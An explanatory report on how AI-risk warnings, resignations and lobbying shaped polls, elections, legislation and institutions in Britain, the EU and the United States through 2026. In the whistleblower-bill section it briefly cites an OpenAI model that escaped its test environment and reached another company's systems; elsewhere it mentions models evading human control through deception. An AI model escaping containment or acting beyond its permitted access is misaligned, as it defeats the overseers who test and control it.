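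The 2023 warnings only partly matched these concerns. Hinton and many early signatories of the pause letter were worried about jobs and misinformation, but they said little about electricity bills or children's safety. The extinction statement addressed none of the areas in Annenberg's table. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, jobs and children likewise ranked at the top and extinction at the bottom. An expert who warns about extinction is therefore asking voters to prioritize something other than the AI problems they already rank highest.

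### What exit polls showed in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centres had helped them. Critics of data centres had done well in the state and local elections of November 2025, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that no exit poll yet showed whether people had voted with the issue in mind. An exit poll in 2026 did cover this question.

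In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. Large majorities, both nationally and in every closely contested Senate race, opposed having one in their community. The way the pollsters asked helps explain why Gallup's figure was 1% or less. Gallup's respondents had to think of a problem themselves, while the exit poll asked specifically about data centres. Voters can call several issues major factors, including some they wouldn't have thought of without a prompt.

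Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but this doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, because Democrats were more opposed to data centres in the first place. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so their opposition apparently didn't outweigh party loyalty.

The economy better explains the overall result. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that the economic issues that had helped Donald Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. In an AP-NORC survey before the vote, living costs also ranked well ahead of AI as a concern, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Data centres may have decided some close races, but an exit poll can't show which ones.

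### Campaign money for and against regulation

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main super PAC networks focused on AI were Leading the Future, which opposed strict regulation and got much of its money from OpenAI-linked donors, and Public First, which favoured regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

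Of that sum, $21.3 million went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. He lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in June. His defeat might discourage other legislators from writing such bills, but it doesn't show that voters disliked his, because there was spending on both sides and primaries also depend on the candidates' records and local support. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

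The networks were more cautious in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) linked the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. If that is right, public hostility to AI influenced the industry's behaviour before anyone voted. The networks could also have preferred safe seats because backing a certain winner is a cheap way to gain a legislator's goodwill.

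*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed in close races lost. Public First called the losses a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. They are weak evidence of that, because Republicans were losing close races for economic reasons that year.

A more widely quoted total is even less informative about AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races decided by 4 November and found that the side favoured by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine. But crypto groups accounted for $170 million of the $250 million (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, 2026). The main crypto network spent $58.6 million on three races it lost, the largest of which was an Ohio Senate race it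 had entered to keep an old opponent out of office. Voters there were not choosing between candidates for and against AI regulation.

### Whether low salience can change quickly

These figures could mean that elected officials can safely ignore worry about AI. Concern about extinction was already widespread in April 2023, yet almost nobody named technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's polls from that month, from December 2023 to June 2024, or from the first seven months of 2026. If so, another warning might raise measured concern by a few points without giving any legislator a reason to fear the next election.

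Jain thinks an issue can suddenly matter much more to voters once the danger becomes real. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little indication of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022. Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to make AI a similar priority. The comparison is limited because the abortion ruling changed the law for millions of people at once, while a warning doesn't change anything in its readers' lives.

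Data centres are the best evidence that opinion about AI can shift this quickly. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that voters supported building them across the country by 65% to 14% in March 2025, but opposed it by 53% to 36% by April 2026. During those months, large construction projects became visible in many communities, and local governments held public hearings on them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a similar shift, starting from a September 2025 poll in which supporters and opponents were almost level.

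The share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects also rose, from 41% to 53% in a year, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

In August 2026 Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, who was running for re-election, announced plans to restrict data centre development. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said he had changed his position after listening to constituents in places such as Archbald, a small town with six data centre campuses under construction. Those residents could name the project they objected to and the official who could stop it, whereas people who fear extinction from AI can seldom do either.

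Opposition to data centres has not so far made people more negative about AI in general. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, about four months apart. Across the full samples, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, whereas concern about extinction has grown mainly among liberals. But the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who wanted more regulation rose by only 3 points. Both changes could be due to chance.

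## What governments did after the 2023 warnings

No government imposed the six-month pause that the pause letter asked for. A pause on advanced AI was still only a proposal in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders renewed his demand for one, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. But in 2023 Britain held a summit and founded an institute to test AI models, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, and the European Union (EU) added rules for the most capable models to a law it was already negotiating. The British prime minister and the president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, both quoted the extinction statement in speeches about their plans.

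A politician can quote a warning without having acted because of it. The order of events rules out only some claims about causes.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Newspapers report the pause letter; Britain publishes its white paper on AI |
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament respond to the pause letter |
| 1 May | Hinton announces his resignation |
| 16 May | Senate hearing with Sam Altman |
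| 24 May | Britain's prime minister meets three AI company heads |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | Seven companies make commitments at the White House |
| 25 July | Senate hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell |
| 13 September | Commission president quotes the extinction statement |
| 26 October | Britain's prime minister quotes it and announces an institute |
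| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 8 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |

### Britain's summit and safety institute

The British government's white paper of 29 March set out a "pro-innovation approach", with no new AI law for the time being. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, which the government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. All three executives signed the extinction statement published six days later. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

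On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the British government as "keenly light touch". A week later, Britain announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety. Soon afterwards, Sunak opened London Tech Week and was asked whether there was an existential risk. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, in The Independent, reported that he spoke first about jobs and misuse, then mentioned "very significant risks that some would call existential".

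Some observers thought the warnings had changed Rishi Sunak's mind. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, wrote on the law blog Inforrm that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving* repeated reports that he was increasingly worried and leaning towards revising the white paper. Both accounts rest on timing and hearsay, which count as weak evidence in process tracing.

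Sunak's speech on 26 October, which LBC covered in *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics and war* (2023), is better evidence. He quoted the extinction statement and announced the AI Safety Institute. In the text, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he put chemical weapons, terrorism and crime ahead of losing control of AI, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people they needn't lose sleep over the risk yet and warned against rushing to regulate.

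The quotation shows that Sunak found the statement useful for explaining his policy, but not that the statement changed his decision, because he had announced the summit more than four months before he quoted it.

Some of the work had also begun before the statement. On 24 April the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and this taskforce later became the institute. The promise came about four weeks after the pause letter, but before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. In April ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, whereas the institute's main task was to test new models for dangers. The extinction statement could have caused that change, but so could the private meeting on 24 May. It is hard to tell which influenced Sunak, because the three company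 heads gave him their views at the meeting and then signed the statement.

National ambition is another possible cause. On 9 November, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that the summit was "a turning point in our history" and went straight on to the size of Britain's AI industry (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Ambition explains well why Britain wanted to host a summit, but not why the summit was about safety instead of investment.

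At Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that questions one of the main arguments for existential risk, describes the summit as a response to that risk. The declaration came close to meeting the extinction statement's only request, which was to make the risk a priority. It did nothing to meet the pause letter's main request, because no country agreed to limit the training of AI models.

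### American hearings, company commitments and an executive order

The US Senate held its first hearing on AI oversight two weeks after Hinton resigned and two weeks before the extinction statement. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), senators said they were meeting because of ChatGPT. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's leading Republican, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, opened by playing a fake recording of his voice reading text written by ChatGPT. He said that perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. None of the senators' opening statements mentioned the pause letter or Hinton.

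At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI tools. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researcher Gary Marcus agreed with him, but IBM's Christina Montgomery saw no need for a new agency. Graham also asked whether drones could choose their own targets, and other senators asked about false election information and songwriters' rights.

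Blumenthal's emphasis had changed by the hearing of 25 July. His witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and noted that many other experts had raised it. He devoted much of his opening to AI that escapes human control, and concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* was meant to collect a handful of quotations, but much more of the hearing dealt with the subject than its compiler had expected.

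The extinction statement might explain this change, because it came out between the two hearings. But Blumenthal had also just read his witnesses' testimony, and he said constituents kept telling him AI was "scary". The warnings may have had their greatest effect on whom the subcommittee invited. They had less effect on Hawley, who in July listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security.

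Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they promoted particular kinds of regulation and dismissed alternatives as infeasible or even anti-American. Her method can identify recurring arguments but can't show that they changed a senator's vote. Her analysis does suggest why a warning from a company head might lead senators towards rules that the company could accept.

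Four days before the July hearing, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included promises on security testing and transparency, but none required a company to stop training any AI system. Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

Biden's executive order of 30 October required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order didn't mention extinction, but the models it covered included ones that might evade human control through deception. The reporting rule met one of the pause letter's lesser requests, which was for governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power.

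That match is weak evidence that the letter caused the rule. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and a federal agency had issued a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Much of the order continued this work, with sections on privacy, civil rights and employment. The warnings could have prompted at most the parts about the most powerful models, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also given officials reason to worry about those models.

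### Late changes to the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the 2023 warnings cannot have prompted it. They may, however, have led the EU to add rules for foundation models. The Act was originally designed to regulate specific uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single use.

The best evidence for this claim is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, a letter published in April 2023 by 12 members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the Act. They rejected some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked the Commission president and Biden to convene a global summit. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two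 members leading work on the Act, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but still treated it as a signal to lawmakers, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*.

This is more direct evidence than anything in the British or American record, because the people negotiating a law cited a warning and promised a specific change in the same document. It still isn't conclusive. The MEPs wrote that the arrival of powerful AI and public access to it had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and mentioned the pause letter only afterwards. The EU's member governments had also put provisions on general-purpose AI into their own draft by December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch, so they must have begun that work before the public had seen ChatGPT. The pause letter may have strengthened the case for tougher rules, but it didn't introduce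 the idea of regulating general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*, a parliamentary committee was already trying to reach a common position on the Act by 26 April.

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then traced the AI Act to a promise in her 2019 political guidelines rather than to the statement. In response to the danger, she proposed a global scientific panel on AI, similar to the one that advises governments on climate change. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, which would speed up some AI development.

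Von der Leyen had also given a reason for taking the warnings seriously three days earlier, when she said in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023) that it was "telling that even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation. The Democratic senator Richard Durbin had made a similar point in May, when he called it historic that large companies were asking senators to regulate them. Both seem to have given the requests more weight because companies usually resist regulation. But a company that asks for rules loses little until a legislature passes them, so the requests were much less costly than they sounded.

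The EU's final AI Act requires companies to document their general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't forbid training models above the threshold. One of its introductory paragraphs mentions that AI could escape human control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that existing rules address issues such as privacy and consumer safety piecemeal and don't treat AI as an existential threat. That describes most of the Act well, but understates its rules for models with systemic risk.

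### What local American officials thought before and after

Hearings and speeches show what a few leading politicians said in public. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger group, asking elected officials in American counties, towns and townships the same questions in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and in May and June 2023 (504 respondents).

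| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance can't explain it. The rise looks much larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but that difference was not statistically significant.

ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation came between the two surveys, and the extinction statement came out around the time of the second. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate a cause, and note that many analysts credit ChatGPT for the surge in AI regulation. The same events could also have caused the rise in general public unease that Pew measured over the same period.

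Officials' expectations about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, on matters such as jobs, surveillance and war, did not change significantly, which is slight evidence that the warnings did not frighten them. But their view of AI's overall effect up to 2100 did become gloomier. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%, while the share expecting a positive one fell from 37% to 22%. This question comes closest to the long-term dangers that the warnings described. However, the researchers also used it to measure the results of an experiment within the survey, which may make the comparison between years less reliable.

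Support for specific policies did not change significantly either, but the survey could easily have missed a change. Each official saw only five of 15 policies, which left about 170 answers per policy in each year. With so few answers, the margin of error on a typical change is around 10 points.

Even a real change among these officials would have had little direct effect on frontier models. In the two surveys combined, 57% of them thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Members of Congress had more power to act. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law.

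### Mentions of extinction in Congress and Parliament

A monthly count of how often legislators mentioned extinction would be a good test of whether the warnings changed political debate, but no published count appears to cover the months before and after spring 2023. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a project that examined British parliamentary speeches, but only from 2015 to 2022.

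The dates of debates are a rough substitute. The MP Matt Warman opened a Commons debate on AI on 29 June 2023 and said it was extraordinary that the House had never held a general debate on the subject. The House of Lords debated the risks of advanced AI on 24 July (Hansard, 2023). Both debates came within two months of the extinction statement, but also within eight months of ChatGPT's launch.

Extinction received attention in Washington, but little in the Senate's main plan for AI laws. The bipartisan road map of May 2024 and its associated material mentioned existential risks just once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). The Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap* was meant to identify areas of consensus, so senators may have largely left the subject out because they disagreed about it. Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter,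 had already complained that Congress needed to "walk the walk and pass the laws", in the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a later count by a blogger, used one AI model to collect public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. Only about 20 of the 535 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The models found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members. The blogger checked many of the quotations but describes the scores as noisy, and a member can worry about AI without saying so in public.

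The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously, about a third of whom were mainly worried about losing a race to China. Two of the quoted remarks refer directly to expert warnings. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat from Florida, pointed out that people who had helped to create AI called it an existential threat. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, said that Congress couldn't ignore the risk while thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about it, even if the chance was one in a thousand. Beyer didn't mention Hinton's resignation, so it is unclear whether it mattered to him. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) also quotes his remark.

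Legislators can also hear the argument from witnesses. At a later House hearing on AI and China, the Republican Dusty Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

The clearest growth in parliamentary support came in Britain. In December 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group, began asking British legislators to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement's first sentence repeats the 2023 extinction statement's claim that reducing the risk should be a global priority. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, 93 in Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, both members of a group that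 works with ControlAI.

The campaign held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and nearly half of those who had not already supported it signed afterwards. That rate may be partly due to which politicians agreed to meet. Still, these legislators could have spoken up in 2023 if the extinction statement alone had persuaded them. It took about three full-time staff to turn the statement into parliamentary support, which fits Levine and Kline's finding about the influence of organised activists.

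ControlAI's work also makes later mentions of the statement harder to interpret. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records that Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech when he quoted the statement in the Lords in January 2026. In a Commons debate, an MP quoted both the statement and Hinton's view that the risk was above 50%, according to Hansard. A simple count of such speeches would not separate the original warning's influence from that of campaigners who kept repeating it.

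### What remained by 2026

Donald Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting rule for powerful models. The United States had founded its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government described its work with more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute continued to study advanced AI, and in January 2026 the House of Lords heard that it was helping the government identify emerging risks from frontier AI, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific review of AI's risks, chaired by Bengio. Its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),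 appeared in February.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They have lasted better than Biden's order, partly because they are law and a new leader can't revoke them alone. The evidence that a warning influenced policy is also most direct for these rules, although most of the AI Act would have existed without the warning.

Britain still had no binding law of the kind ControlAI's signatories wanted. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes.

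In September 2026, members of both parties in the US Senate were drafting an AI safety bill. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people with knowledge of the negotiations, the bill was largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Nobody in the 2023 US hearings had credited a bill to Hinton's resignation.

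## The 2024 OpenAI resignations and the laws that followed

In spring 2024 several researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and one of them risked nearly $2 million to keep his right to criticise the company. He risked much more than people did by signing the pause letter or the extinction statement. The clearest effects were on rules about speaking out. OpenAI dropped contract terms that had kept former staff silent, and a year later senators introduced a bill to protect AI employees who report dangers. There is much less evidence that the resignations led to limits on AI development.

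### Who left OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. In May, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned too. They had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

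The team's share of resources supports Leike's complaint. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. According to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised, the team got only about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI dissolved the team when Leike left and planned to move the team's work into broader research. Leike urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture, but he could no longer help them do it. One drawback of resigning in protest is that the company loses an employee who argued for caution.

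More safety researchers had left by August, along with John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Schulman went to Anthropic, which was also building frontier models, so his departure was hardly a protest against building them. Miles Brundage left in October. He had led a team working on policies for the company and for society (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The number of departures is therefore a poor guide to the number of public warnings.

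### The exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement made it hard for outsiders to learn why people were leaving. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the document, reported in Vox on 17 May that it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

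Under such terms, a former employee's silence reveals very little, because anyone who had signed would say nothing, whether contented or worried. The public would hear criticism only from people willing to risk losing their shares.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article that argues for stronger legal protection, puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million. If he thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would cancel his shares, he accepted an expected loss of about $1 million. Someone who didn't believe in the danger would have needed to gain more than that from being believed to come out ahead.

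OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it. Piper then described documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity.

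On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By that account Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal was still a costly signal, because he refused without knowing how the company would respond.

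The evidence that the report caused OpenAI to drop the terms is unusually strong. Six days after it appeared, the company sent a message withdrawing the same terms that Piper had published, and Altman publicly disowned them. OpenAI is very unlikely to have dropped them that week for some other reason.

But OpenAI was responding to a scandal about contracts, not to an argument about the dangers of AI. It also lost little by giving up a penalty it said it had never used. Satisfying Leike would have meant moving a large amount of computing power from products to safety research, and OpenAI dissolved his team instead.

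### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Less than two weeks after the company backed down, these employees evidently still thought that criticising their employer by name could harm them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company who signed by name.

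The signatories mentioned dangers ranging from inequality to human extinction, but they didn't ask for a pause, a licence or a limit on computing power. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies should not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
- They should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
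- They should let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets are protected.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories conceded that once a company had an adequate anonymous route, staff should use it first. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, when many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Companies or legislators could meet these demands without slowing AI development, which made them much easier to grant than the pause letter's main request.

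### The federal whistleblower bill

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues call it Congress's first serious attempt to write whistleblower protections specifically for AI. The sponsors' summary of the bill (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025) overlaps with the 2024 letter on some points.

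| Concern in the 2024 letter | Sponsors' summary of the bill |
|---|---|
| The law ignores dangers that are not illegal | Covers failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security |
| Companies may retaliate against critics | Offers reinstatement, back pay and compensation |
| Staff need to be able to warn the public | Stresses disclosures to the federal government, including Congress |
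| Staff need an anonymous route | Not mentioned |

The first row is the closest match. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate its importance with the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and told a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them, because most protections for private-sector staff cover only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing.

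The announcement blames AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" for discouraging whistleblowers, though it names neither OpenAI nor anyone who left it. OpenAI's agreement had banned people from mentioning it, so senators could hardly have cited such terms if nobody had disclosed them. Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, which endorsed the bill, said it "answers the call" for protection of AI employees. This is good circumstantial evidence of influence, though weaker than a sponsor crediting Kokotajlo or the letter would be.

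The resignations probably gave the senators a vivid example of the problem, but much of the bill's solution already existed. Coons said he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about their products' risks than regulators do, and his office linked the bill to his earlier work on the transparency of online platforms. The phrase "substantial and specific danger", which Sayidali and colleagues call the bill's defining feature, comes from the law that protects federal employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also covers reports of "AI security vulnerabilities", which the 2024 letter did not raise.

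Grassley's bill has moved slowly. It had five cosponsors when Coons announced it and six by June 2026, when Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the committee on health, education, labour and pensions has jurisdiction over the bill, and only one of its 23 members had cosponsored it. Grassley's office publicised a letter in which 22 groups urged that committee's chairman to support the bill.

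In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment also covered contractors. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

Legal protection would make a warning weaker evidence of the whistleblower's sincerity. Kokotajlo's refusal was convincing partly because it could have cost him a fortune. If a law guaranteed that whistleblowers kept their jobs and shares, an insincere person would risk less by speaking out. However, protected staff could give investigators more detail, which might make their disclosures easier to check, and that would often be more useful to a regulator than proof of sincerity.

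### California's law and broader federal bills

California acted before Congress did. Its 2025 law SB 53 protects employees who disclose safety risks, but only if the danger is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected an AI model to break into one company's computers might not meet that test. The law therefore addresses the signatories' complaint about legal but dangerous conduct only for the most extreme risks. The 2024 letter may have influenced the law, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

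State protections could also be temporary. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft law that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI's dangers. Obernolte had also introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, so a legislator can support protecting people who warn about AI without supporting strict state rules for it.

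On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill's main requirements for developers of the most advanced models include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). These requirements go well beyond protecting whistleblowers and address the signatories' complaint that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments. However, a company could meet all of them and still train larger models.

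No evidence directly links this bill to the people who left OpenAI in 2024. Obernolte justified it by citing the pace of AI progress, the need to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and the aim of keeping the United States ahead, and a legislator could have reached the same view without having heard of Kokotajlo.

### Later departures

Other insiders later gave warnings too, including Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI. In January 2025 he warned that AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity in their pursuit of AGI (Fortune, 2025). Grassley introduced his bill less than four months later, but the agreements it was meant to counter had been public since May 2024.

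In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the company, warning that "the world is in peril". Around the same time Zoe Hitzig quit OpenAI and argued in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a blog post that covers both departures, adds that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, the second dedicated safety team it had dissolved in under two years. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction barely changed between June 2025 and April 2026, so any effect of Sharma's warning on the public was too small or too brief for those polls to detect.

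Some insiders are fired, and the reason can be hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation. Other employees may conclude it is safer to keep quiet.

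### Jacob Coxon and the response in Congress

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a much faster response. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He believed OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

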